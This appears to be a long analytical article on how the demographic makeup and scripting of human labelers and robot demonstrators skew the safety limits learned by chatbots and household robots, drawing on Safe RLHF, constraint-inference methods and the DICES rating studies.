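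Chinese companies are planning much larger pools. According to Rest of World, which covers technology outside the West, the online retailer JD.com is working with the city government of Suqian to produce 10 million hours of robot training data in two years. Residents of a "data collection neighborhood" earn money by filming their chores, and workers at an elderly care center and a kiwifruit farm wear head-mounted cameras. JD.com eventually wants 100,000 of its employees and 500,000 outside workers to take part. Even 600,000 people could be a skewed sample if most of them need the money or are at home all day.

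Hu (2026) reports in *Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots* that Longyu Big Data accepts only high school graduates aged 18 to 40. Nearly 60% of the roughly 100 people collecting robot data for the firm are stay-at-home mothers working part-time. A mother in her 50s whom Rest of World interviewed in Shandong province, and who would be too old for Longyu, films chores for six hours a day at 20 yuan (about $3) an hour. Other Chinese companies recruit through social media and offer about the same hourly pay, according to The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data*.

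Recordings made by mothers may still leave out life with children. One of the Longyu workers recorded herself picking up building blocks and toy cars while her two children slept. A robot could learn from her videos how to handle toys, but not what she does when a toddler grabs for the same car.

Ego4D, a research collection of first-person video that Grauman and colleagues described in 2022, shows that the makers of such recordings can publish much more about their participants. It had 931 participants in nine countries, and the researchers published the participants' self-reported ages, genders and occupations. Ego4D is not a representative sample of the world, and the researchers built it for computer vision research rather than to train household robots. But developers can at least see who is missing from it, which they can't do with the commercial recordings.

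### How scripts override habits

A worker's habits can affect a recording only where the instructions leave some choice. NDTV Profit's *How AI Companies Hiring Small Town Workers To Train Robots*, which relays November 2025 reporting by the Los Angeles Times, describes how Naveen Kumar folds towels for Objectways. He follows a fixed list of hand movements and starts over if he misses a step or takes more than a minute. He and his colleagues sometimes delete 150 to 200 videos because of small errors in folding or placement.

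If the client wants towels folded in thirds, every video it accepts will show that fold, even if everyone in Kumar's family folds towels in half. The robot will learn the client's norm, and it would learn the same fold if a retired woman from Ohio replaced Kumar. Her grip and speed might differ from his, and the robot may learn those differences. But if arthritis made her slow, the one-minute limit would exclude her.

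Recording rules can also remove evidence that a robot might learn a limit from. The Chennai housewife's app sounds a loud "hands not detected" alert when she isn't recording properly. The same alert would probably sound if a worker paused outside a room with her hands at her sides because a relative was changing. She would have good reason to cut the pause or film somewhere else, and then the robot's training footage would not show her waiting.

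Scripts also undermine constraint inference, which treats an unused shortcut as evidence that the shortcut is forbidden. Kumar may skip a quicker fold only because the client would reject the video, but an algorithm that didn't know about the script could conclude that the fold was forbidden. Even academic studies have such rules. Vanc and colleagues told their participants not to touch the camera mount, so a robot that learned to avoid it would have learned a limit set by the researchers.

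Clients and data companies control the setting too. At the Objectways studio, trainers work in furnished fake apartments, where staff change the wallpaper after several thousand hours of filming to give clients variety. The new wallpaper may help a robot recognize different bedrooms, but no one sleeps in them or minds who walks in. Recordings from the studio could teach a robot that bedrooms are open to everyone, even if the workers would never enter a relative's bedroom uninvited.

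Some demonstrators have more freedom. The DROID collectors chose their own scenes and listed tasks that could be done there. Software then picked tasks from the list at random so that the collectors would not favor easy ones. RoboTurk's tasks had several acceptable solutions, and the researchers wanted people to try different strategies. The demonstrators' judgment could shape these recordings more than it could shape Kumar's, so the makeup of the demonstrator pool matters more for these datasets.

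People who film unscripted housework at home contribute even more of their own habits, though paying them can change what they do. Sneha Jegadish, a 24-year-old in Karur, told NPR that her mother had to teach her the chores when she took the job, because she had never done them growing up. The robot is therefore partly learning her mother's methods. The woman in Shandong cleans so often for the camera that her apartment is now spotless. Her videos would train a robot on far more wiping of clean surfaces than most homes need.

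### Recording in one country and selling in another

Most Objectways clients who want first-person videos of household chores are in the United States, according to NPR. Their robots are unlikely to end up in many homes like those where the Indian workers film. One household robot on the market costs $20,000, and the head of Objectways expects robots to cost more than human labor in India. The company's Indian clients want help with other jobs, such as tapping rubber trees and dusting solar panels in remote areas.

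The mismatch is smaller in China, where companies can record demonstrations in the same country where they hope to sell their robots. Rest of World reports that analysts think this may help Chinese robots adapt to homes there. But Hu quotes the head of a data collection company who expects the work to move to smaller cities, where land and labor are cheaper. If the first buyers live in Beijing and Shanghai, their homes and habits may differ from those of the people who trained their robots.

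Few people live with these robots yet. MERICS, a research institute that studies China, estimates that the country made about 90% of the world's humanoid robots in 2025. Those robots went mainly to training centers, research laboratories, logistics and manufacturing. Developers therefore have to choose a target population for household robots before they have many customers to study.

Objectways tries to correct the mismatch for its American clients by paying people in the United States to film their housework. Rajeshkumar Ramaswamy, an employee, used plates to explain why American data is needed. Many Indians eat from stainless steel plates, which a robot can grip hard or drop without damaging them. The same grip could shatter the ceramic plates many Americans use.

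The difference in this example comes from the plates rather than the people handling them. An American might grip a steel plate just as hard, so Objectways could fix the problem by stocking its Karur studio with ceramic plates. New furnishings wouldn't be enough to teach a robot when to enter an occupied bedroom, because the recordings would also need someone in the bedroom and a demonstrator who is free to stay outside.

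## How the makeup of a pool enters a learned limit

When workers can judge or act for themselves instead of following a script, the makeup of the pool can change the limit a system learns. A skewed pool of labelers shifts the boundary between safe and unsafe, and a small pool of demonstrators can teach the system a ban nobody intended.

### The arithmetic for two groups

Suppose a target population consists of two groups, A and B. Group A supplies a share *p* of the pool's labels and makes up a share *q* of the population. Members of A call a certain answer unsafe at a rate *a*, and members of B do so at a rate *b*. The pool's unsafe rate is then *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, and the population's is *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*. Subtracting the population's rate from the pool's gives the error that skew causes:

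error = (*p* − *q*) × (*a* − *b*)

The error in a pool's unsafe rate is the skew in its makeup multiplied by the difference between the groups' rates. If group A calls an answer unsafe 35% of the time and group B 65%, a population that is half A and half B has an unsafe rate of 50%. If A supplies two thirds of the pool's labels, it is overrepresented by about 17 percentage points, and the difference between A's rate and B's is −30 points. Multiplying them gives an error of −5 points, so the pool's unsafe rate is 45%.

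If a developer settles each answer by majority vote, a five-point difference between the pool and the population can be enough to change the label. If the population is evenly split on whether an answer is safe but 55% of the pool calls it safe, three labelers drawn at random from the pool will return a majority for "safe" about 57% of the time, and 101 labelers will do so about 84% of the time. Hiring more labelers from the same pool therefore makes the answer more likely to be labeled safe, even though half the population disagrees.

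Skew changes the majority label only when people are closely divided. With the same skew and the same gap between the groups, the label changes only if the population's unsafe rate is between 50% and 55%, so an answer that 90% of the population calls unsafe keeps its label.

The error is zero if either factor is zero. A pool with the same makeup as the population gives the right rate however much the groups disagree, and a pool with no members of B still gives the right rate if A and B judge alike. With the rates above, a pool of only A would be off by 15 points.

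Groups that agree on average can still disagree about particular answers. Suppose group A is more lenient than group B about political jokes and stricter by the same amount about medical advice. If a pool has too many raters from A, its unsafe rate might be five points too low for the jokes and five points too high for the advice. A developer who compared only the overall rates, with equal numbers of jokes and advice answers, would miss both errors because they cancel out.

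The formula also assumes that labelers from A judge the way the rest of A does, but people who take labeling work may judge differently. If A's labelers call the answer unsafe only 30% of the time, compared with 35% for A as a whole, the pool's rate drops by another three points, to about 42%. Weighting each group by its share of the population can cancel the error from skew, but it can't correct for labelers who differ from the rest of their group.

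### From a shifted rate to a looser limit

Safe RLHF, the method that Dai and colleagues developed, shows how such a shift can reach a chatbot. Let *R*(*y*, *x*) be the reward model's score for an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, and *C*(*y*, *x*) the cost model's score, which is positive for unsafe answers and negative for safe ones. Training then tries to solve this problem:

maximize the average of *R*(*y*, *x*), subject to the average of *C*(*y*, *x*) + *d* ≤ 0

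The developer chooses *d*, and a higher value makes the limit stricter.

When the cost model is trained, each safety label adds a penalty of −log σ(*sC*), where *C* is the model's score for the answer and *s* is +1 if the labeler called the answer harmful and −1 if not. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. If labelers call a type of answer harmful at a rate *u*, and nothing else influences its score, the total penalty is smallest when σ(*C*) = *u*, or equivalently *C* = log(*u*/(1 − *u*)).

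A representative pool, with its unsafe rate of 50%, would therefore give the contested answer a cost of zero, on the boundary. The skewed pool, at 45%, would give it a cost of about −0.2, on the safe side. The chatbot can now give this answer more freely, and it can also give some worse ones, because the limit applies to the average cost. With *d* at zero, ten answers with a cost of −0.2 offset one with a cost of 2, the score for an answer that 88% of labelers call unsafe. In practice, the cost model also learns from comparisons and generalizes between prompts, so the numbers would differ.

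Dai and colleagues enforce the limit by subtracting λ times the cost from the reward. During training, they raise λ while the average cost is above the limit and lower it once the average is within the limit. If a lenient pool supplies the labels, the chatbot appears to meet the limit sooner. Training then penalizes harm less, even though part of the population would still object to some of the chatbot's answers.

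Testing the chatbot with the same labelers who helped train it would not reveal whether its users are stricter than they are. Crowdworkers for Dai and colleagues judged 53% of the original model's answers harmful on a set of test prompts, compared with 2.45% after three rounds of training. Users stricter than these workers would find more than 2.45% of the final answers harmful.

### Leniency and ordering

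Two groups of labelers can agree on which answers are worse even if one group is more lenient. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about mixing bleach and ammonia. The chatbot could refuse to answer, warn that the mixture gives off toxic gas, or explain how to produce as much gas as possible. Nearly everyone would rank the refusal as least harmful and the instructions as most harmful. But a strict labeler might mark the warning unsafe because it reveals that the mixture produces toxic gas, while a lenient labeler might mark it safe.

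Groups can also differ in ordering, meaning they disagree about which of two answers is worse. One group might think it worse for a chatbot to insult a religion than to tell someone to skip a prescribed medicine, while another thinks the opposite.

A difference in labelers' leniency affects safety labels but leaves harmlessness comparisons unchanged. When a labeler says that one answer is more harmful than another, the cost model's training adds a penalty of −log σ(*C*(more harmful) − *C*(less harmful)), where *C* is the cost the model assigns to an answer. The penalty depends only on the gap between the two costs, so adding 1 to the cost of every answer would leave it unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore cannot determine where safe ends and unsafe begins.

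If a pool's leniency lowered every cost by the same amount, a developer who knew that amount could correct the limit by raising *d*, but no value of *d* can correct a difference in ordering. The two-group formula also applies to ordering if the unsafe rate is replaced with the share of people who consider the insult more harmful. If that share is 35% in A and 65% in B, the population is evenly split, but only 45% of the skewed pool considers the insult more harmful. A cost model that learned only from these comparisons would give the medical advice the higher cost, and a chatbot trained with it would tend to choose the insult over the advice.

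Leniency can still affect comparisons when labelers must weigh harm against helpfulness. If asked which answer about bleach is better overall, the strict labeler might choose the refusal and the lenient one might choose the warning, even though both think the refusal is less harmful. Direct preference optimization would then train the model on that difference, although it uses no safety labels.

Dai and colleagues found some evidence that people disagree more when they have to weigh helpfulness against safety. Their crowdworkers agreed with one another 69% of the time when comparing answers for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety, but only 61.7% when giving a single overall preference. Some of the extra disagreement may come from different views about how much risk a useful answer justifies, and some from confusion about a harder question.

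The researchers also had people and GPT-4 compare the models for harmlessness, and their judgments nearly matched. This agreement is useful evidence that training moved the chatbot in the right direction, but it is weak evidence about leniency. Strict and lenient judges can agree on which of two models is safer and still disagree about whether either is safe enough.

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that comparisons can also distort the boundary. When a labeler compares two harmless answers, training raises the harm score of the slightly worse one, which could end up on the unsafe side. They point out that six answers to a prompt produce 15 comparisons but only six safety labels, so the comparisons could outweigh the labels. This count seems to overstate the problem for Safe RLHF. In the formula that Dai and colleagues give, each comparison also includes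 a penalty for each answer's safety label, so six answers produce 30 label penalties and 15 comparison penalties.

The Safe RLHF cost model does make mistakes. In one of Pandit and colleagues' examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the chatbot suggests calling a locksmith. The cost model scored this reply as unsafe, perhaps because it mentions lockpicks. Pandit and colleagues instead train a cost model only on safe-or-unsafe labels, so it depends entirely on which replies labelers consider unsafe. They limit labelers' discretion with a strict rule that any information with a possible malicious use is unsafe, whatever the user's purpose. That rule would probably reduce differences between groups of labelers, but it would also make the cost model stricter than many people want.

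### How missing behavior becomes a ban

A limit learned from demonstrations can depend on what nobody in the pool did. Scobee and Sastry assume that people choose a path with probability proportional to e raised to the path's reward, so they usually take good paths but sometimes worse ones. Their algorithm uses this assumption to predict how often people would do each thing if nothing stopped them. It then looks for the ban that rules out the most predicted behavior without ruling out any recorded path.

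Suppose a robot is learning to carry laundry to a balcony. The route through a bedroom is two steps shorter than the only alternative, and each step reduces the reward by one unit. Without a ban on the bedroom, the algorithm would predict that about 88% of people go through it. If no demonstrator does, a ban explains the recordings far better than chance, so the algorithm adds one.

In their tests, Scobee and Sastry stopped adding bans when another would improve the fit between predictions and recordings by 0.1 or less, measured by KL divergence. The formula implies that the algorithm can ban an act missing from the recordings only if it predicted the act in at least about 10% of them. False bans are therefore most likely on attractive shortcuts, which the algorithm predicts many people will use.

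A single demonstrator can determine whether the algorithm bans the bedroom. Suppose going through it is harmless, but only 5% of people do so and the rest go around out of habit. The chance that none of ten randomly chosen demonstrators goes through it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 50 demonstrators, the chance falls to about 8%.

Skew can cancel the benefit of a larger pool. Suppose the 5% are all older people, who make up half the population, so that one older person in ten uses the shortcut. If only a tenth of the demonstrators are older, just 1% of the pool would use it on average. A pool of fifty demonstrators would then have about a 60% chance of including no one who uses the shortcut, about the same as ten people chosen at random from the population.

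Recording the same ten people again does not solve this problem. If none of them ever goes through the bedroom, a thousand videos of them carrying laundry will show the same thing as ten. But constraint inference can treat each video as independent evidence. Scobee and Sastry's likelihood formula makes this assumption, as does Anwar, Malik and colleagues' *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Under the formula, a ban on the bedroom makes each recording about eight times as probable, and these factors multiply, so ten recordings favor the ban by more than a billion to one. Scobee and Sastry's rule for when to stop adding bans does not give a ban more support simply because there are more recordings, but it also does not take into account how many people were recorded.

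Extra recordings would help if everyone occasionally used the shortcut. If each of the ten went through the bedroom on 5% of trips, five trips each would be as informative as one trip by 50 people. Scobee and Sastry's simulations are closer to this case. They found that more demonstrations led to fewer false bans, but they drew every demonstration afresh from the same model of behavior, so their result does not show that repeated recordings of a few people would also reduce false bans.

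Recording the same people doing other chores can also help. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) note in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that a limit learned from one task tends to forbid everything the demonstrator did not do, even if it is safe. To address this, they combine demonstrations of several tasks that share the same limits. A worker who avoids the bedroom when carrying laundry may still go in to make the bed, and a recording of that would rule out a blanket ban on entering. But if ten young workers never help an older relative out of bed, recording them doing more chores in their own homes will not supply the missing demonstrations.

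Even varied tasks rarely identify a limit exactly. Kim and colleagues give a condition that would guarantee exact identification, but it requires as many distinct expert strategies as there are combinations of situation and action. In Scobee and Sastry's simulated grid, which has 81 squares and eight moves, that would mean 648 strategies. Kim and colleagues therefore aim for a robot that performs well and is about as safe as its demonstrators, even if it hasn't learned the true limit.

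### When one person breaks a rule

Adding demonstrators makes false bans less likely, but it also raises the chance that someone will break a genuine rule and so keep Scobee and Sastry's method from learning that rule. The table gives the chance of each error for demonstrators chosen at random from the population. It assumes that anyone who would do the act does it while recording.

| Demonstrators | Chance that nobody does a harmless act that 5% of people do | Chance that somebody breaks a rule that 0.1% of people break |
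|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 1% |
| 50 | 8% | 5% |
| 200 | less than 0.01% | 18% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 63% |

JD.com plans a pool of hundreds of thousands of people. For nearly any household rule, a pool that large would almost certainly include someone who breaks it. A developer could remove the recordings that break a rule before running the algorithm, but would have to decide which ones those are, which is what the algorithm was supposed to find out.

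Soft constraints avoid this problem because they limit only the average number of violations. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for learning them. If a developer tolerates one uninvited bedroom entry per 100 visits, a single entry in 1,000 demonstrated visits would not prevent a robot from learning to stay out.

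The makeup of the pool still matters for a soft constraint, and the two-group formula now describes its effect on the average. If younger people enter uninvited on 1% of visits and older people on 3%, an evenly split population averages 2%, while a pool that is two-thirds younger people averages about 1.7%. One unusual person barely changes the average, but a large group with different habits can change it noticeably.

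Gaurav and colleagues tested their method on recordings of German highway traffic, among other data. It learned which combinations of speed and distance to the car in front were acceptable, and because of averaging, an occasional tailgater would not stop it from learning the limit. But the acceptable distance came from the drivers on those roads. If drivers elsewhere usually leave more room, they might find a car trained on this limit too aggressive, and more recordings from the same highways would not change that.

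### Avoiding something that nobody forbids

Constraint inference has more trouble when demonstrators avoid an act for reasons other than a rule, such as a client's script or a recording rig that won't fit through a door. Anwar and colleagues illustrate their method with a traveler who takes the longer of two routes because a lion is sitting on the bridge along the shorter one. A system trained only on the detour learns to avoid that bridge but not the reason for avoiding it, and it would learn the same thing from a traveler who disliked the view.

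An algorithm can easily mistake the effect of unrecorded effort for a ban. In the laundry example, suppose the bedroom door is heavy, and opening it with a full basket takes as much effort as five steps. The shortcut is then worse than the longer route by three steps, and we would expect only about 5% of people to use it. If the algorithm accounts for the door, it predicts that few people will take the shortcut and adds no ban when none do. If it counts only the steps, it still predicts that 88% will go through the bedroom, so it infers from the missing shortcut that entering is forbidden.

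This is a known weakness. Liu and colleagues explain that different combinations of goals and limits can account for the same behavior, which is why most methods assume that the goals are known. Gaurav and colleagues also make this assumption, and expect that if demonstrators performed a task poorly, their method would infer nonexistent limits that made the poor performance look optimal. Anwar and colleagues add a penalty that favors as few limits as possible. It should remove limits that explain little, but a false ban on the bedroom would remain because it appears to explain so much.

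Researchers can more easily tell habits from limits if they can record the same people before and after a limit applies, much as Scobee and Sastry used walks with and without the obstacle. Someone who always keeps to the left would do so in both sets of recordings, so the algorithm would be less likely to mistake the habit for an obstacle. This comparison is harder in a home, where people already follow rules about bedrooms, so nobody can record how they behave without those rules.

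If every demonstrator follows a script that avoids the bedroom, the two-group formula gives an error of zero, but the robot can still learn a ban that neither group believes in. Recording the client's instructions and excluding scripted choices from constraint inference might prevent this.

If the data don't record a burden that affects how demonstrators act, the makeup of the pool can matter even when everyone agrees about the rules. Suppose young and old people all think it is fine to carry laundry upstairs, but older people find the stairs tiring and take a longer route. A robot trained only on older demonstrators could learn that the stairs are forbidden, while a mixed pool would include people who climb them. A survey of their values would show no difference between the groups.

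Methods that allow for different tastes offer only limited help so far. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) simulated two groups of travelers, one that preferred grass and one that preferred rocks, with water off-limits to both. Their algorithm correctly inferred both preferences and the ban on water, but it also banned some harmless squares that neither group had visited. They warn that if the threshold for adding a ban is too low, the algorithm will forbid places that the travelers "simply disliked".

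Shah and colleagues also compared their method with a version that assumed everyone had the same preferences. Averaged over 50 simulations, separating the groups raised the share of inferred bans that were correct only from 86% to 87%, and the share of real bans found from 94% to 96%. Both gains were much smaller than the variation between simulations. Separating the groups helped the algorithm explain their routes slightly better, but it could not show whether an unvisited square was forbidden or merely out of the way. Some other methods infer separate limits for different demonstrators, but they also depend on working out why someone avoided something.

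A developer could settle some of these cases by asking the demonstrators. A worker who went around the bedroom could say whether she would have minded the robot going through it. Her answer would be a safety label, so the developer would not have to guess from her route. Comparing demonstrators' answers could also show that groups disagree even when they took identical routes.

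## Do demographic groups disagree about what is unsafe, and by how much

Demographic groups differ in what they call unsafe, and the gaps are wide on some chatbot conversations. But people within a group usually differ from one another more. Some disagreement has little to do with values, because labelers misread the task, interpret a vague policy differently, or change their answers from one day to the next. The evidence comes from research datasets that, unlike the OpenAI and Anthropic surveys, record both the judgment and the background of the person who made it.

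### Many people rating the same conversations

Most labeled datasets have three to five ratings per item, which is too few to compare groups. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected far more. They started with conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer, and asked raters to judge the chatbot's last reply. One part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from a pool of 173 people in the United States and India. The other has 350 conversations, and each of its raters judged all of them.

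For the smaller set, the researchers wanted 120 Americans, with equal numbers in each combination of three age groups and four ethnic groups. They recruited 123 and then dropped 19 for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the 104 who remained, 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Nearly half (49) belonged to Gen Z, the youngest group. Balancing the sample this way makes the groups easier to compare, but it also means the average rating doesn't estimate American opinion.

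In one of these conversations, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) that 61 of the 104 raters called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe, and the rest were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. Both groups were small, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 60 percentage points. The researchers also chose this conversation as an illustration, so its gap is probably wider than most. Women and men differed much less, at 61% and 55%.

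Raters within a group also disagree with one another. Aroyo and colleagues measured agreement among raters of the same ethnicity in several ways. Latine raters agreed most by one measure, but by two others, White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least.

The way researchers combine answers can also affect the gaps between groups. Raters answered 16 to 24 questions about each reply, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. Homan and colleagues counted a reply as unsafe for a rater if that person answered "unsafe" to any of them. Under this rule, a rater who mistakenly answered "unsafe" 1% of the time would mark about 21% of harmless replies as unsafe when each reply had 24 questions. A group could therefore look stricter because its members object to one kind of content, or because some of them were careless.

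### How large the gaps are

Homan and colleagues combined both parts of DICES, which gave them 252 raters, 1,340 conversations and about 100,000 overall judgments. Many of these judgments come from the same person or concern the same conversation, so they are not independent. To account for this, the researchers used a multilevel model. It estimates how strict each rater is and how unsafe each conversation seems, along with the effects of ethnicity, gender, age and education.

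They report the effects as odds ratios, but they use a probit model, whose estimates don't translate directly into odds. A probit model treats each rating as the result of whether a hidden score crosses a threshold. The table converts the estimates from their simpler model into percentages. In each row, the first rater has a 30% chance of marking a reply unsafe, and the second rater differs only in the trait shown.

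| First rater (30% chance) | Second rater | Second rater's chance | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | South Asian | 73% | 60–83% |
| White | Indigenous | 62% | 38–82% |
| White | Latine | 39% | 26–54% |
| White | Black | 35% | 22–50% |
| White | East Asian | 12% | 6–21% |
| Man | Woman | 38% | 29–48% |
| College degree | High school or less | 40% | 28–52% |
| Gen Z | Gen X or older | 14% | 11–17% |

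Raters with the same recorded traits also differ widely. If a typical rater in such a group has a 30% chance of marking a reply unsafe, one stricter than 84% of the group would have a 65% chance, and one more lenient than 84% would have an 8% chance. That spread is much larger than the gap between women and men, or between Black and White raters.

The largest gap in the table, between South Asian and White raters, may reflect country as much as ethnicity. Many of the 46 South Asian raters were probably in India, where the researchers recruited for the larger set of conversations. The model has no separate term for country, so it can't show whether South Asian Americans would differ nearly as much from White Americans.

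Younger raters were stricter on average, according to the paper's estimates. (One passage states the opposite, but the table, figure and discussion all show younger raters as stricter.) The average doesn't predict which age group will be stricter in every conversation. In the lynching example, 67% of raters from Gen X or older called the reply unsafe, compared with 55% of Gen Z.

The gap between men and women also seems to vary by ethnicity. In a second model, which allows for this, if a man has a 30% chance of marking a reply unsafe, a woman of the same ethnicity has about a 39% chance if they are White, 57% if South Asian and 15% if East Asian. The evidence that the gap differs from the one among White raters is stronger for East Asian raters than for South Asian raters, for whom the uncertainty range includes no difference. But the study had only 24 East Asian raters in total, so a few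 women with unusual ratings could have produced much of the East Asian pattern.

Homan and colleagues conclude from this second model that ethnicity has no clear effect on its own. This seems to contradict the table, mostly because of how the model divides up the effects. Once the model includes combinations of traits, its estimate for "South Asian" covers only South Asian raters in the baseline categories for the other traits, such as men. The estimates for the combinations contain the rest of the gap.

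Groups can also differ in how they respond to severity. In-house experts had rated the severity of some of the conversations, from benign to extreme. From the lowest rating to the highest, an Indigenous rater's estimated chance of marking a reply unsafe rose from 20% to 53%, while a White rater's rose by only 11 points. A uniformly stricter limit would not correct this difference. But only ten raters were Indigenous, and the category combined people as different as Native Hawaiians and Mexican Indigenous people.

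The small numbers matter even more for education. Homan and colleagues call it "staggering" that having no more than a high school education made Indigenous raters so much more likely to mark content unsafe. Their ratio is 3.12, but its 95% range is 0.79 to 15.71, so the result is also compatible with a small effect in the other direction.

Overall, the model with combinations and the simpler one both explained about 60% of the variation in ratings, and a model with no demographic information explained 59%. Background can still matter, because the model without demographics estimates how strict each rater is, and that estimate already includes whatever the person's background contributes. If a developer knows how strict each labeler is, also knowing their age and ethnicity does little to improve predictions of their labels.

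The paper also reports that recorded traits explained about 28% of the variation when the estimates for individual raters and conversations were left out. That 28% includes the phase of data collection as well as demographics, and the last phase had more unsafe conversations by design, so the figure does not measure the effect of demographics alone.

### Country, beliefs and experience

Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) looked more directly at country in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, an early analysis of the 990 conversations. They collected 40 ratings per conversation from a pool of 96 people in the United States and India and measured how often pairs of raters answered the 24 safety questions differently. On average, two Americans differed on about one question per conversation and two Indians on a little more than two. Women agreed with one another more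 than men did, and their ratings differed significantly from men's.

These distances show that the groups rated differently, but not which group was stricter. People who answer "safe" to almost everything will agree with one another even if they don't share a considered view, so the higher agreement among Americans could reflect shared norms or fewer objections.

The same study shows how easily a small panel can miss such disagreement. On about a quarter of the conversations, "safe" and "unsafe" each received between 15 and 25 votes. If 15 of 40 raters call a reply unsafe and 25 call it safe, a panel of five drawn at random from them will have a majority for "unsafe" about 26% of the time. The label from such a small panel depends heavily on which raters happen to be chosen, whatever groups they belong to.

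Demographic categories are partly stand-ins for beliefs and experiences that are harder to measure. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and colleagues asked about raters' attitudes as well as their backgrounds. According to a summary by Homan and colleagues, 641 people rated the same 15 social media posts, and 173 people rated a larger set of about 600. Some posts were anti-Black, some were vulgar, and some used African American English. Raters' characteristics were more closely related to whether they flagged the anti-Black posts as offensive than to how they rated the other two kinds. Averaging across all the posts would therefore have understated the disagreement over racism.

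Homan and colleagues also describe a 2021 study by Kumar and colleagues, in which 17,280 people rated more than 48,000 posts from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ raters were more likely to call posts toxic, and people who often saw others targeted by toxic content were less likely to do so. Perhaps exposure makes people less sensitive to such content, or people who are less bothered by it spend more time where it is common. In either case, full-time labelers, who see a lot of offensive material, may be more lenient than other people of the same age, gender and ethnicity.

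How much groups can disagree also depends on how divided people are overall. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, collected ten people's choices on each of 2,262 everyday dilemmas. In one, a manager who fears layoffs as much as the rest of the team asks whether to admit it, and nine of the ten people advised hiding the fear. If 90% of a population split into two equal groups agreed with that advice, the groups could differ by at most 20 points, with 80% agreement in one and 100% in the other. But if one group were only a tenth of the population, all its members could disagree and overall agreement could still be 90%.

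### Why a weak predictor can still shift the average

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of treating a fact about a group as if it described each member. In the lynching conversation, someone who guessed that every Black rater had called the reply unsafe and that no White rater had would be wrong about 16 of the 48 people. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* against using their group comparisons to predict individual decisions.

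Explained variance measures how much of the spread in people's answers a trait accounts for. For those 48 raters, ethnicity accounts for about 11%, even though the gap between the groups was 34 points. The makeup of the pool can therefore matter even when explained variance is low.

Suppose a population consists of two equal groups, and 40% of one and 60% of the other call an answer unsafe. The average is 50%. If "unsafe" counts as 1 and "safe" as 0, the variance of individual answers is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's rate is 0.1 away from the average, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01. Group membership therefore explains 0.01/0.25, or 4%, of the variance. Someone who used it to predict individual answers would be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% by random guessing.

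Now suppose five-sixths of the labelers come from the stricter group. The two-group formula gives an error of 1/3 × 20, or about 6.7 points, so the pool's unsafe rate is 56.7%. The trait shifts the average by this much even though it explains only 4% of the variance.

The two measures differ because explained variance depends on the square of the gap, while the shift in the average depends on the gap itself. If the gap were 10 points instead of 20, group membership would explain only 1% of the variance, but the same pool's average would still be off by more than 3 points. Likewise, a skewed pool could still shift the average in the onion soup experiment, where four traits explained 8% of the variance.

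More labelers would reduce chance errors but not the shift caused by the skewed pool, which is almost 7 points at every size. With ten randomly chosen labelers, chance typically moves the unsafe rate about 16 points up or down, so the shift would be hard to notice. The typical effect of chance falls to 5 points with 100 labelers and about 1.6 with 1,000, when the shift would be about four times as large.

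Many datasets have only a few labels per answer, so each answer's rating depends largely on which raters happened to label it. A demographic skew among raters can still affect a trained model because the model learns from thousands of answers. If one group is stricter about a whole category, such as insults about religion, it shifts the labels in the same direction throughout that category, while differences between individual raters mostly cancel out.

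Individual differences in strictness average out only if there are many labelers, not just many labels. In 2022, about 15 Mechanical Turk workers supplied most of the comparisons from Anthropic's main group of workers. If labelers vary in strictness as much as the DICES raters did, the average strictness of 15 randomly chosen people would typically be off by about as much as the average gap between women and men. With so few labelers, which individuals the company hires can matter more than whether it hires equal numbers of each gender.

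### Misread tasks and vague policies

Two groups of labelers can label the same content differently for reasons other than their values. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three sources of disagreement. Labelers may misunderstand the task or do it badly. The policy may be ambiguous, for instance if it bans offensive language without saying whether a history lesson may quote it. Or labelers may understand both the task and the policy and still disagree about what is harmful.

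Developers could ask labelers to explain each answer, but this is expensive, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each person's working rules from the labels alone. They call the result an Annotator Policy Model, and build it in four steps:

1. A language model reads texts from a safety dataset and lists the words and phrases that bear on safety. Software then removes near-duplicates and groups related terms, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" become "ammunition". For the first dataset, this left 483 concepts.
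2. Software records which of these concepts each text contains. The concepts describe what is in the text, such as a mention of a weapon, without judging whether it is harmful.
3. For each labeler, an algorithm looks for a simple model that predicts that person's labels. One version consists of rules such as "unsafe if the text mentions a weapon and the chatbot gives instructions". A text counts as safe unless at least one rule applies.
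4. The researchers compare two labelers by looking for rules that one has and the other lacks.

The researchers first tested the method where they knew the answer. They told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The method detected this difference from the labels. The features it found only for the first copy all concerned drugs, and those it found only for the second all concerned weapons. On ordinary labels from five language models, it predicted 71% to 83% of unseen answers correctly, so it captures much but not all of a labeler's behavior.

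Any two of these language models also gave conflicting labels for 10% to 20% of the items in a set of questions and answers about drugs and weapons, even though the models do not differ in age, gender or nationality. Some disagreement among people may likewise come from the task rather than from their backgrounds.

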